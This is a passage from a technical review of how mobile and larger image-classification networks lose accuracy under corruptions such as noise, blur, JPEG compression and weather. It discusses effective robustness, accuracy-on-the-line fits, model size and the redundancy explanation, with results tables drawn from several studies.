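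In *From Code to Field*, LCNN, a lightweight network developed for mango-leaf diagnosis, had the lowest mCE of the five networks and did particularly well on blur and digital distortions. ResNet-50 was similar to ResNet-101 overall but notably more sensitive to blur. LCNN's result doesn't transfer to ImageNet, because its design suits a narrow task with few classes, where a large general-purpose network may have little to offer. It does show that a small network doesn't always lose more accuracy to blur than a large one.

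### JPEG compression and other digital corruptions

The most extreme result in this group is SqueezeNet's on JPEG compression, where its accuracy falls by 39.5 points, from 58.2% to 18.7%. AlexNet loses 17.2 points and ResNet-50 loses 22.8. JPEG saves space by dividing an image into small blocks and discarding fine detail within each, which leaves visible block edges at strong settings. This is one of the mildest corruptions for AlexNet, but it harms SqueezeNet about as much as defocus blur does.

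The available comparisons suggest that other mobile networks do not have the same problem with JPEG compression, which matters because phones and cameras use it constantly. In the street scenes, MobileNetV2 scores 27.2% under JPEG compression and ResNet-50 scores 27.4%, so the gap between them on clean images almost disappears. Kamann and Rother also tested segmentation systems outside the DeepLab family. Of these, Gated-Shape CNN had the highest clean score, 80.9%, but dropped to 12.0% under JPEG compression. In the CIFAR-10-C experiment, which may be weaker evidence, MobileNetV2 scored higher under JPEG compression than under any other corruption.

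Roy and colleagues varied compression in finer steps, lowering the JPEG encoder's quality setting from 30 to 0. No network lost accuracy until quality dropped to about 20. Below that, MobileNet and ResNet-50 both deteriorated sharply, while VGG, Inception and the capsule network continued to work well even near the lowest setting. MobileNet behaved like the larger ResNet-50, so the split was again not between mobile and large networks. On those simple datasets, moderate compression did no measurable harm, and the damage came at settings where a person would notice the loss of quality.

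SqueezeNet's second-worst corruption, relative to AlexNet, is pixelation, with a corruption error of 109. Larger networks also do badly on it. VGG-11 has far more parameters than SqueezeNet and a clean error more than ten points lower, yet it scores 107, and VGG-19 scores 102. Small size therefore can't be the whole reason for SqueezeNet's weakness on pixelation. On JPEG compression, no other network in that comparison has an error close to SqueezeNet's 134. VGG-11 scores 100 and VGG-19 scores 94.

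In the street scenes, color and contrast changes widen MobileNetV2's gap to ResNet-50 more than compression does. MobileNetV2 trails by 8.0 points when contrast changes and by 8.9 when color saturation changes, roughly twice its deficit on clean images. Geometric distortion, the outward bulging that wide-angle lenses produce, lowers each system's score by about seven points and leaves the gap at 4.0. Based on these figures, a designer of a driving camera would have reason to check exposure and color processing before lens shape.

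### Weather

Brightness, which Hendrycks and Dietterich class as weather because it varies with daylight, is the mildest corruption for every network in their comparison. Even SqueezeNet keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that brightness changes removed about 17% of quantized MobileNetV2's clean accuracy and 16% of ResNet-18's at the same precisions. The two networks are also nearly tied on the benchmark's severe corruptions.

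Fog separates mobile from larger networks more clearly. On ImageNet-C, SqueezeNet has a corruption error of 97 in fog, slightly better than AlexNet, while ResNet-50 has 66. SqueezeNet's accuracy is 21% and ResNet-50's is 46%. Fog lowers contrast over large areas but leaves the outlines of objects partly intact. ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet more in fog than on any other corruption except brightness. In the street scenes, MobileNetV2 scores 47.4% in fog and ResNet-50 scores 55.9%. This 8.5-point gap is nearly twice the gap on clean images and close to the gap when contrast is reduced or increased.

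Frost on the lens reduces MobileNetV2's accuracy to 17.3% and ResNet-50's to 22.8%. In the mango-leaf study, LCNN had the best overall score but was also weak on frost and fog. This suggests a pattern, since the networks and tasks have little in common, but three different small networks in three studies are weak evidence for a general rule, and on CIFAR-10-C the deficit in fog was smaller than average.

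Snow is an exception to this pattern in street-scene segmentation, where MobileNetV2 scores 13.7%, ahead of ResNet-50 at 12.0% and ResNet-101 at 11.9%. On ImageNet-C, SqueezeNet nearly matches AlexNet on snow but is twenty points behind ResNet-50. MobileNetV2's small advantage in segmentation has little practical value, because even Xception-65, the best DeepLabv3+ backbone that Kamann and Rother tested in snow, reached only 19.3%, which is too low to rely on safely in a snowstorm.

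## How much of the gap follows from lower accuracy on clean images

The simplest explanation for the gap is that mobile networks are weaker classifiers. MobileNetV2 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, so it should also make more on corrupted ones, even if noise and blur harm both networks equally. SqueezeNet beats AlexNet on clean images but loses to it on corrupted ones, so lower clean accuracy can't fully explain every network's losses on corrupted images. It could still explain most of MobileNetV2's. To check, we need to know the corrupted accuracy that networks with a given clean accuracy usually reach.

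### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks. One falls from 80% to 75% when the test images change, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The other network is still more accurate on the changed images, but only by one point, after starting ten points ahead. Ranking the two by accuracy on the changed images would hide this, so Taori and colleagues compare each network with what its clean accuracy predicts:

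effective robustness = corrupted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

Here β is a baseline they get by fitting a line to the accuracies of many standard networks, which are trained in the ordinary way without special measures for robustness. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one that scores three points above it has an effective robustness of +3.

They fit the line to the logits of the accuracies, because the trend in raw percentages curves near 0% and 100%. The logit is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the accuracy as a fraction. It stretches the ends of the scale, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. Some studies instead use the probit, a similar function based on the normal distribution.

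A straight line on such a scale can predict a gap that widens under corruption. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line for CIFAR-10 networks in fog:

probit(accuracy in fog) = 0.834 × probit(clean accuracy) − 0.228.

By this formula, a network with 95% clean accuracy should score about 87% in fog, and one with 90% should score about 80%. The gap grows from five points to seven, although both networks lie exactly on the line. So the growth in MobileNetV2's deficit to ResNet-50, from four points on clean images to seven on ImageNet-C, is not by itself evidence of a special weakness.

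A network with high effective robustness can still be less accurate on corrupted images than a standard network. One ResNet-50 in Taori and colleagues' collection, trained on images with heavy added noise, has 53.1% accuracy on clean images and 34.9% on corrupted ones. It loses only 18.2 points, compared with 34.5 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but the ordinary network is more accurate on both clean images (76.1%) and corrupted ones (41.6%). Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a change to a network raises its accuracy on the altered images.

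### Which corruptions follow the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of such lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, training more than 3,000 classifiers. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers include the first MobileNet, MobileNetV2 and several ShuffleNets, along with large networks and older methods such as nearest neighbors. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line captures, where 1 is a perfect fit.

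For fog, R² is 0.990 across 790 models. It is at least 0.94 for seven other CIFAR-10-C corruptions: brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, spatter, elastic stretching and color saturation. Miller and colleagues then varied a ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, its learning rate, the length of training, and the number of training images, which they cut from 50,000 to as few as 1,000. All of these changes moved the network along the fog line, so a small or half-trained ResNet scores about the same in fog as any other classifier with its clean accuracy. This is the best evidence for the simple explanation. Because the fit is so tight, any separate fog penalty on mobile networks is likely to be small, at least on small images.

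The R² for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C is only 0.44, so two networks with the same clean accuracy can have very different accuracy on noisy images. Miller and colleagues propose a reason, using a simplified model in which the images of two classes form two clouds of points. A linear classifier projects the clouds onto one direction. If s is the separation between the clouds in that direction and n is the spread within each, the probit of the classifier's accuracy is proportional to s/n. If a corruption multiplies s by α and n by γ in every direction, it multiplies the probit of every classifier's accuracy by α/γ, so all the classifiers stay on one line.

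Pixel noise instead adds the same variance, v², in every direction, which changes the ratio to s/√(n² + v²). It does the most damage to a classifier that relies on a direction with little natural spread. Suppose one classifier uses a direction with s = 1 and n = 1, and another uses a direction with s = 0.1 and n = 0.1. With the probit of accuracy equal to s/n, both are 84% accurate on clean data. Noise with v = 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%.

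Miller and colleagues checked this idea by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, so that it was stronger where the images vary more. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The model is much simpler than a convolutional network, but it correctly predicted which kind of noise would restore the line. It also suggests that a mobile network could be fragile under noise without being worse on clean images if it depended more on faint detail, though the experiment doesn't test whether mobile networks do.

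For many corruptions, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. Clean accuracy therefore predicts corrupted accuracy better for ordinary photographs than for tiny ones. A network's result for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence of whether its corrupted accuracy is unusual for its clean accuracy.

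Clean accuracy can also fail to predict accuracy on changed images at all. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides from a hospital whose images were not in the training set. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Clean accuracy also stops being a useful predictor when every network scores close to 100%. On a Tamil handwriting benchmark, for example, networks above 97% still differ widely under corruption. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even reverse the correlation, so that networks with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the changed data. A company that trains a mobile network on its own messy data can't assume that the ImageNet pattern holds.

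Baek and colleagues offer a way to check whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images without labelling those images. They measure agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer. In their tests, whenever accuracies followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed nearly the same line, and when accuracies followed no clear line, agreement didn't either. An engineer with several trained networks and unlabelled pictures from a foggy camera could therefore see whether clean accuracy is a sound basis for choosing among the networks. Where the line held, the method estimated accuracy on the new images to within two percentage points on average.

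### Why six scores disagree about ResNet-18 and ResNet-50

Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 shows how much the choice of score matters when clean accuracy differs. Benz, Zhang and colleagues tested PyTorch's versions of both on ImageNet-C in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020). The accuracies they report on corrupted images differ by 0.2 points from those calculated earlier from rounded corruption errors. The relative mCE values are from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

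| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.8% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Corrupted accuracy | 32.9% | 39.2% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy drop | 36.9 points | 36.9 points | Tie |
| Retention | 47% | 52% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 84.7 | 76.7 | ResNet-50 |
| Relative mCE | 103.9 | 105.0 | ResNet-18 |

ResNet-50 is 6.3 points more accurate than the other model on both clean and corrupted images. Both models lose 36.9 points to corruption, and ResNet-50 retains a larger share of its accuracy only because it starts at 76.1% rather than 69.8%.

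ResNet-50's lead on clean images also accounts for the difference in mCE, which measures error on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's. ResNet-50's mean error on corrupted images is 6.3 points lower than the smaller network's, and AlexNet's is 78.9%. Dividing 6.3 by 0.789 gives 8.0, the difference between 84.7 and 76.7. This eight-point improvement doesn't show that the larger network resists corruption better, because its lead on corrupted images is no larger than its lead on clean ones.

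Relative mCE slightly favors ResNet-18, even though the two networks' mean drops are tied, because a lost point counts for more on some corruptions than on others. Compared with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 loses 2.7 points more under elastic stretching and 3.8 points less in fog. It loses fewer points across the two corruptions but scores worse, because a lost point counts for more under elastic stretching. The 2.7 points raise its score on that corruption by 13, while the 3.8 points lower its fog score by only 10. The difference of 1.1 in the final average reflects these weights, not a general advantage for the smaller network.

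In Xiao and colleagues' measurements, MobileNetV2 lost 39.4 points on corrupted images and kept 46% of its clean accuracy. Dividing its mean error of 66.8% by AlexNet's 78.9% gives an approximate mCE of 85. This shortcut works well for the two ResNets, where it gives 85.0 and 77.1. By mCE, MobileNetV2 is therefore level with ResNet-18. Its accuracy drop is 2.5 points larger than that of either ResNet in Benz and colleagues' tests, but this difference is less certain because the figures come from separate studies.

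### How far MobileNetV2 falls below the line

Taori and colleagues publish clean and corrupted accuracies for about 200 networks, including several mobile ones. Their corrupted accuracy averages 38 test sets rather than ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions. These test sets cover 20 kinds of corruption, most of them in two versions, one generated in memory and one read from stored JPEG files. For both ResNets, the 38-set average is about two points higher than the ImageNet-C average, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.

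The predictions in the table come from a logit line fitted to 24 general-purpose networks in this data: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and the standard VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and DenseNet models. The line is

logit(corrupted accuracy) = 1.35 × logit(clean accuracy) − 1.84,

with an R² of 0.85. The fit left out the mobile networks, so their distance from the line shows how they compare with larger designs.

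| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 34.0% | 36.1% | −2.1 |
| MnasNet | 73.5% | 36.4% | 38.6% | −2.2 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 69.4% | 30.9% | 32.4% | −1.5 |
| NASNet-A-Mobile | 74.1% | 44.8% | 39.6% | +5.2 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 31.3% | 35.6% | −4.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% | 33.0% | +5.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% | 32.9% | +2.1 |
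| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 40.5% | 38.3% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | 43.2% | −1.6 |

MobileNetV2 is about two points less accurate on corrupted images than its clean accuracy predicts. This shortfall is small, because the 24 networks themselves typically differ from their predicted accuracy by about three points. Two other mobile networks, MnasNet and ShuffleNetV2, fall short by similar amounts, but a fourth, NASNet-A-Mobile, is five points more accurate than predicted. Mobile networks as a group therefore do not consistently fall short.

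MobileNetV2 trails ResNet-50 by 7.6 points on corrupted images in this data, and the line predicts a gap of about 7. A line through the five ResNets alone predicts a gap of about 6. In Xiao and colleagues' data, a straight line between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 predicts 34.9% corrupted accuracy for a network with MobileNetV2's clean accuracy, which accounts for 5.5 points of a 7.2-point gap. By these estimates, lower clean accuracy predicts at least three quarters of the gap between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50.

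Clean accuracy explains much less of the gap to ResNet-34, which beats MobileNetV2 by only 1.4 points on clean images but by 6.5 on corrupted ones. The general line predicts little more than 2 of those 6.5 points. Clean accuracy seems to explain so much of the gap to ResNet-50 partly because ResNet-50 also does worse than the line predicts. Over this range, a typical network gains about 1.6 points of corrupted accuracy for each extra point of clean accuracy, but going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 gains only about 1. MobileNetV2 looks fragile compared with the smaller ResNets, but roughly average for its accuracy compared with ResNet-50.

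Clean accuracy may predict corrupted accuracy without causing it. Extra capacity could improve each separately and produce the same line. The estimates show only that most of the gap to ResNet-50 can be accounted for without a special weakness to corruption.

Networks score lower on ImageNetV2, a new set of undamaged test images that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, than on the original test set. Clean accuracy predicts this drop almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues measure effective robustness, the difference between a network's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted from its clean score, and report −0.1 points for MobileNetV2 and −0.8 for ResNet-50. Since MobileNetV2 does about as well as predicted on new undamaged images, any further loss on corrupted images that its clean accuracy doesn't explain is specific to corruption. Clean accuracy predicts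 accuracy on corrupted images far less closely. VGG-13 and GoogLeNet have nearly equal clean accuracy, at 69.9% and 69.8%, but score 28.5% and 38.8% on corrupted images.

### CondenseNet and others of similar clean accuracy

Another way to remove the effect of clean accuracy is to compare networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this to test whether small networks might be more robust, reasoning that simpler models often generalize better. They chose CondenseNet, a compact relative of DenseNet that saves computation by using sparse convolutions and removing filter weights. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

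| Network | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 |
| CondenseNet | 26.3% | 80.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| CondenseNet, more heavily pruned | 28.9% | 84.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |

CondenseNet's clean error is 0.7 points higher than DenseNet-121's, but its mCE is 7.4 higher, equivalent to nearly six points of corrupted accuracy. At a rate of about 1.6 points of corrupted accuracy per point of clean accuracy, the clean difference would account for about one of those points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that CondenseNet was slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy, and that making models smaller for mobile devices does not improve robustness.

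The result refutes the idea that small networks are more robust because they are simple, but it is much weaker evidence that small size causes fragility. VGG-19 with batch normalization is far larger than CondenseNet and slightly more accurate on clean images, yet its mCE is slightly worse. Without batch normalization, VGG-19 has an mCE 4.3 points higher than even the heavily pruned CondenseNet, although VGG-19 has the lower clean error. CondenseNet's small size therefore appears to reduce its robustness when it is compared with DenseNet-121, but not when it is compared with VGG-19.

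DenseNet-121 is the better comparison because it is more closely related to CondenseNet. But CondenseNet is smaller and has sparse connections and pruned weights, and any of these differences could explain the gap. DenseNet-121 is also unusually robust for its accuracy. Its mCE is 3.3 lower than ResNet-50's even though its clean error is 1.7 points higher, so a network can be much less robust than DenseNet-121 and still be typical for its accuracy.

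The two CondenseNets allow a fairer test of size than VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 because they belong to the same family, though they are only one pair. The more heavily pruned version has 2.6 points more clean error and an mCE 3.8 higher, which corresponds to a loss of about three points of accuracy on corrupted images. The expected loss is 2.6 points at the ResNets' one-for-one rate and about four points on the general line. Further shrinking therefore reduced robustness about as much as expected from the loss in clean accuracy.

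## Model size, computing cost and robustness

Larger networks usually classify corrupted images more accurately than smaller versions of the same design, but the gain varies widely. Accuracy on these images can also differ more between two designs with the same number of parameters than between the small and large versions of a single design.

### Enlarging one design

The tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich include four pairs of networks from the same family, and they supply the error rates and both mCE columns in the table. The gain in corrupted accuracy is estimated by multiplying the fall in mCE by AlexNet's mean error of 78.9%. The last column shows how much corrupted accuracy a typical network gains when its clean accuracy improves by the same amount, based on the general line fitted earlier to Taori and colleagues' data.

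| Change | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Gain, clean accuracy | Gain, corrupted accuracy | Gain predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 to VGG-19 | 31.0% to 27.6% | 93.5 to 88.9 | 123.3 to 122.9 | 3.4 points | 3.6 points | about 5 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.2% to 23.9% | 84.7 to 76.7 | 103.9 to 105.0 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points | about 10 |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 | 25.6% to 22.9% | 73.4 to 66.4 | 92.8 to 84.6 | 2.7 points | 5.5 points | about 5 |
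| ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 | 22.9% to 21.0% | 68.2 to 62.2 | 88.6 to 80.1 | 1.9 points | 4.7 points | about 4 |

All four larger networks do better on corrupted images. For VGG, as for the two ResNets compared earlier, the gain is about the same as on clean images, and relative mCE hardly changes. For DenseNet and ResNeXt, the gain on corrupted images is at least twice the gain on clean ones, and the accuracy drop shrinks by nearly three points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that these larger models' gains in robustness are substantially larger than their gains in accuracy, and that even deeper and wider models might be more robust.

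In all four pairs, the larger network gains little robustness beyond what its higher clean accuracy predicts. Among networks this accurate, an extra point of clean accuracy usually comes with nearly two points of accuracy on corrupted images. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101 exceed the line's prediction by a point or less, which is too little to interpret because the line comes from a slightly different set of corruptions. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 gain less than it predicts.

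The larger networks also give steadier predictions on ImageNet-P's image sequences. With AlexNet's rate of changed predictions set at 100, DenseNet-121 scores 56.4 and DenseNet-161 scores 46.9. The smaller ResNeXt scores 52.4 and the larger one scores 43.2.

The gain also depends on which trained copies a study compares. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, tested pretrained copies of many of the same networks, again with AlexNet as the reference. mCE fell from 72.1 for DenseNet-121 to 69.1 for DenseNet-161, less than half the earlier gain. It fell from 69.8 for ResNeXt-50 to 52.9 for ResNeXt-101, almost three times the earlier gain. It also fell from 68.0 for ResNet-50 to 56.7 for ResNet-101, but was 57.0 for ResNet-152, which has 16 million more parameters than ResNet-101.

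These uneven steps probably reflect training as well as size. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that reaches 80.1% accuracy on clean images, four points more than Hendrycks and Dietterich's, and a DenseNet-121 that is only about one point better than the earlier one. The ResNet weights probably come from a newer training recipe.

### The redundancy explanation

Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity" keep large models stable on corrupted images. The idea is that a large network has several neurons that detect the same feature, so an error in one matters less.

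Simple arithmetic shows when this would work. Suppose n neurons carry the same feature, each with an error of variance σ², and the network averages them. If the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/n, so four neurons halve the typical error. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

which never falls below ρσ², however many neurons there are. Noise in an image reaches every neuron, and two neurons that compute exactly the same function of the pixels make exactly the same error. Redundancy therefore helps against corruption only if the copies respond to it differently.

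Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, measured redundancy directly, though only on clean images. They switched off randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer of wide trained networks and tested the networks without retraining. About 100 of 512 neurons were enough to classify the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, and about 200 of 1,024 were enough for CIFAR-100. Beyond that point, the test error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, as error does when independent measurements are averaged. Any sufficiently large group of neurons could also reconstruct the rest of the layer, apart from small uncorrelated errors, so the wide layer worked like several copies of a narrower one.

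These copies appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the network reached zero error on its training images. Most ImageNet networks don't reach zero training error, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives this as a reason not to expect redundant representations in them. The gains for DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101 are ImageNet results, so this kind of redundancy is unlikely to explain them. Looser redundancy in earlier layers is still possible.

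Width does not guarantee redundancy either. *Frivolous Units* (2019) compares two groups of networks that differ only in how their weights were initialized. In one group, wider networks had many more strongly correlated neurons, but in the other, correlations rose only slightly with width.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) compares very small networks that tell the digit 4 from the digit 9. The network of size 64 scored higher than the network of size 24 at every level of Gaussian noise. With a 7×7 patch of the image blank, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.847 at size 24, 0.860 at size 48 and 0.862 at size 64. The paper presents these scores as evidence of redundancy, but greater capacity could produce them in other ways.

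Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by averaging its predictions over ten crops of each image. This raised accuracy, but mean corruption error (mCE) improved no more than the gain on clean images would suggest. All ten crops contain the same fog or noise, so their errors are probably correlated, and averaging can reduce only the errors that differ between crops.

Redundancy is a plausible guess about why large models do better on corrupted images, but no one has tested it directly on ImageNet networks. The test would be to remove the redundant neurons from a large network and check whether it loses more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones.

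### Larger mobile networks are not always more robust

Mobile networks are the best-known exception to the benefit of size. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 networks from 15 families on ImageNet, using the same recipe for all the convolutional ones. Three of the families were mobile networks: MobileNetV2 at four width multipliers from 0.5 to 1.4, MobileNetV3 at five from 0.35 to 1.4, and ShuffleNetV2 at four from 0.5 to 2. In most families, including ResNet and RegNetX, larger models were more accurate and more robust, but in the three mobile families they were "not necessarily more robust than smaller models".

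That statement covers adversarial attacks, "natural" noise, and "system" noise together, the last of which comes from differences in how software decodes and resizes images. It doesn't specify for which of these the larger mobile networks failed to improve. The abstract states more broadly that increasing the size of some lightweight architectures cannot improve robustness, which readers could easily take to include robustness to fog and blur.

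In a second experiment in the same paper, Tang and colleagues trained three supernets, large networks that contain many smaller ones with shared weights. One was based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet. They drew 200 smaller networks of varying size from each. In all three supernets, larger networks resisted natural noise better. They also resisted adversarial attacks better in the ResNet supernets, but not in the MobileNetV3 one. Size had no clear effect on resistance to system noise in any of the three.

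For ordinary corruptions, the larger sample contradicts the broad claim. Two hundred networks show a trend more reliably than four or five, and because they were trained together, differences in training recipe can't explain it. But networks that share weights may behave differently from networks trained alone. "Natural noise" also includes more than corruption. Besides ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, it covers undamaged photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and objects from classes absent from the training data.

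Tang and colleagues say they did not investigate the causes of some of their findings. One cause may be that the training recipe they used for all their models suited the mobile networks poorly. Their widest MobileNetV3 reached only 69.2% on clean images, less than the 72.0% that Sandler and colleagues reported for MobileNetV2 at standard width. Changing only the optimizer raised its clean accuracy to 73.6% and also improved its score on ImageNet-C. If the recipe hurt the wide versions more than the narrow ones, robustness would appear not to grow with size, even in a design that can benefit from being larger.

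### Small networks that match ResNet-50

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared parameter count, memory and arithmetic across 326 image classifiers. The rank correlations between these measures were all above 0.85, so parameter count is a reasonable guide for matching designs by computing requirements over a wide range of sizes. They still advise caution, because parameter count does not fully capture efficiency.

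Models with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robustness. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 each have about 25 million parameters, but Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and 68.2 for ResNeXt-50. That gap is larger than the one between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, even though DenseNet-161 has more than three times as many parameters as DenseNet-121. Wang and colleagues tested differently trained copies of ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 and found ResNet-50 slightly ahead, so ResNeXt-50's advantage in the earlier tests can't be a fixed property of its design.

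The table gives a selection of Wang and colleagues' results, ordered by size.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt-S | 5.6 million | 80.0% | 51.8% | 61.2 | 81.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 75.6% | 43.2% | 72.1 | 93.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.1 million | 77.8% | 47.0% | 66.8 | 86.4 |
| EdgeNeXt-B | 18.5 million | 83.0% | 58.1% | 53.2 | 72.1 |
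| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.3 million | 79.3% | 53.7% | 58.9 | 74.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.1 million | 79.7% | 44.5% | 69.8 | 99.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 80.1% | 46.4% | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 million | 81.9% | 55.4% | 56.7 | 76.9 |

EdgeNeXt-S has less than a quarter of ResNet-50's parameters and almost exactly the same clean accuracy, but it is 5.4 points more accurate on corrupted images. Because their clean accuracy is so close, this is a difference in effective robustness. EdgeNeXt-S also does better on two other benchmarks. On ImageNet-C̄, which contains ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, its mCE is 60.7 and ResNet-50's is 68.7. ImageNet-3DCC uses the scene's three-dimensional geometry to make its corruptions more realistic, and the gap there is smaller, at 59.1 against 61.7.

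This result shows that a network with few parameters need not be fragile. It is weaker evidence about MobileNetV2, because EdgeNeXt combines convolution with self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, and Wang and colleagues class it as a transformer. The training recipes also differ between networks, so the advantage could come from the architecture, the recipe or both.

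EfficientNet-B2 is closer in design to MobileNetV2, because it is a convolutional network built from similar inverted residual blocks. It has about a third as many parameters as ResNet-50, and is 2.3 points less accurate on clean images but 0.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Different input sizes complicate this comparison, since EfficientNet-B2 normally takes images 260 pixels wide and ResNet-50 takes images 224 pixels wide.

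EdgeNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 each have an mCE about eight points lower than their smaller relatives, although EfficientNet-B4 also takes larger images. This is further evidence that lightweight designs can become more robust when enlarged.

Across 35 networks, Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell roughly in a straight line as parameters increased to about 100 million, then improved very little. Increasing MaxViT, a transformer, from 119 to 212 million parameters lowered mCE only from 46.5 to 46.0. But VOLO, another transformer, improved more, from 46.9 to 42.9 between 86 and 295 million parameters. These two results do not establish a limit for mobile networks, because MobileNetV2 would have to grow almost thirtyfold to reach 100 million parameters. The straight line also does not predict how much MobileNetV2 would improve by growing, because it is fitted across many different designs.

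In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) compared twelve networks on a single ImageNet-C̄ corruption that draws lines across the image. They found that model size correlated strongly with accuracy on the corrupted images, but judged architecture to be more important. Swin-T, a transformer with 28 million parameters, scored 55.3%, while a ResNeXt-101 with 83 million scored 51.9%.

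The paper's own results also show that training has a large effect. Two ResNet-50s with nearly equal clean accuracy, 75.9% and 75.3%, scored 35.0% and 21.8% on the corrupted images. The first was trained on labelled images, and the second learned its features without labels. This 13-point difference arose with no change in architecture or size, so comparing architectures that were trained differently can't establish that architecture matters most.

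### A small network for mango leaves

LCNN leads by a wide margin in the mango-leaf study, *From Code to Field*, with an mCE of 48.9 against 100 for the reference model, ResNet-101. VGG-16 follows at 63.4, then Xception at 94.5 and ResNet-50 at 105.3. VGG-16 is by far the largest of the five models but ranks second, so robustness neither rises nor falls steadily with size.

The ResNets are weak baselines here. ResNet-101 recognizes only 68.1% of the clean leaves and ResNet-50 71.1%, while LCNN recognizes 99.5%. Both ResNets started from ImageNet weights and probably never adapted properly to the new task. Much of LCNN's lead in mCE therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. ResNet-101 has the best relative mCE, at 100 compared with 134.7 for LCNN, because a network that starts at 68% has less accuracy to lose. Besides its weakness in fog, LCNN makes more errors than ResNet-101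 when contrast or color saturation changes.

The robustness test also seems to include corrupted copies of images the networks had already seen, because the researchers corrupted all 4,000 photographs in the collection, 80% of which had been used for training. LCNN's clean accuracy supports this reading, since it is 99.5% in the robustness test but 97% on the images held out from training. The result is therefore poor evidence of how the networks would compare on new orchard photographs.

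### Speed and robustness on Tamil handwriting

*uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) offers a more even comparison. Nine networks with ImageNet weights were retrained with the same settings to recognize 156 classes of handwritten Tamil characters. Each was tested on ten corruptions at five severities, with different training and test images in each of five rounds. The reference for mCE is VGG-16 with batch normalization, which scores 1. Throughput is the number of images processed per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor.

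| Network | Parameters | Throughput | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy under moderate Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 (width 0.5) | 0.5 million | 30,591 | 97.3% | 1.55 | 11.2% |
| MnasNet (width 0.5) | 1.1 million | 12,750 | 97.1% | 1.85 | 0.7% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.2 million | 10,242 | 97.7% | 1.25 | 68.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.8 million | 7,240 | 95.7% | 1.10 | 94.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.7 million | 6,479 | 96.3% | 0.98 | 94.7% |
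| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.2 million | 5,110 | 97.8% | 0.91 | 84.7% |
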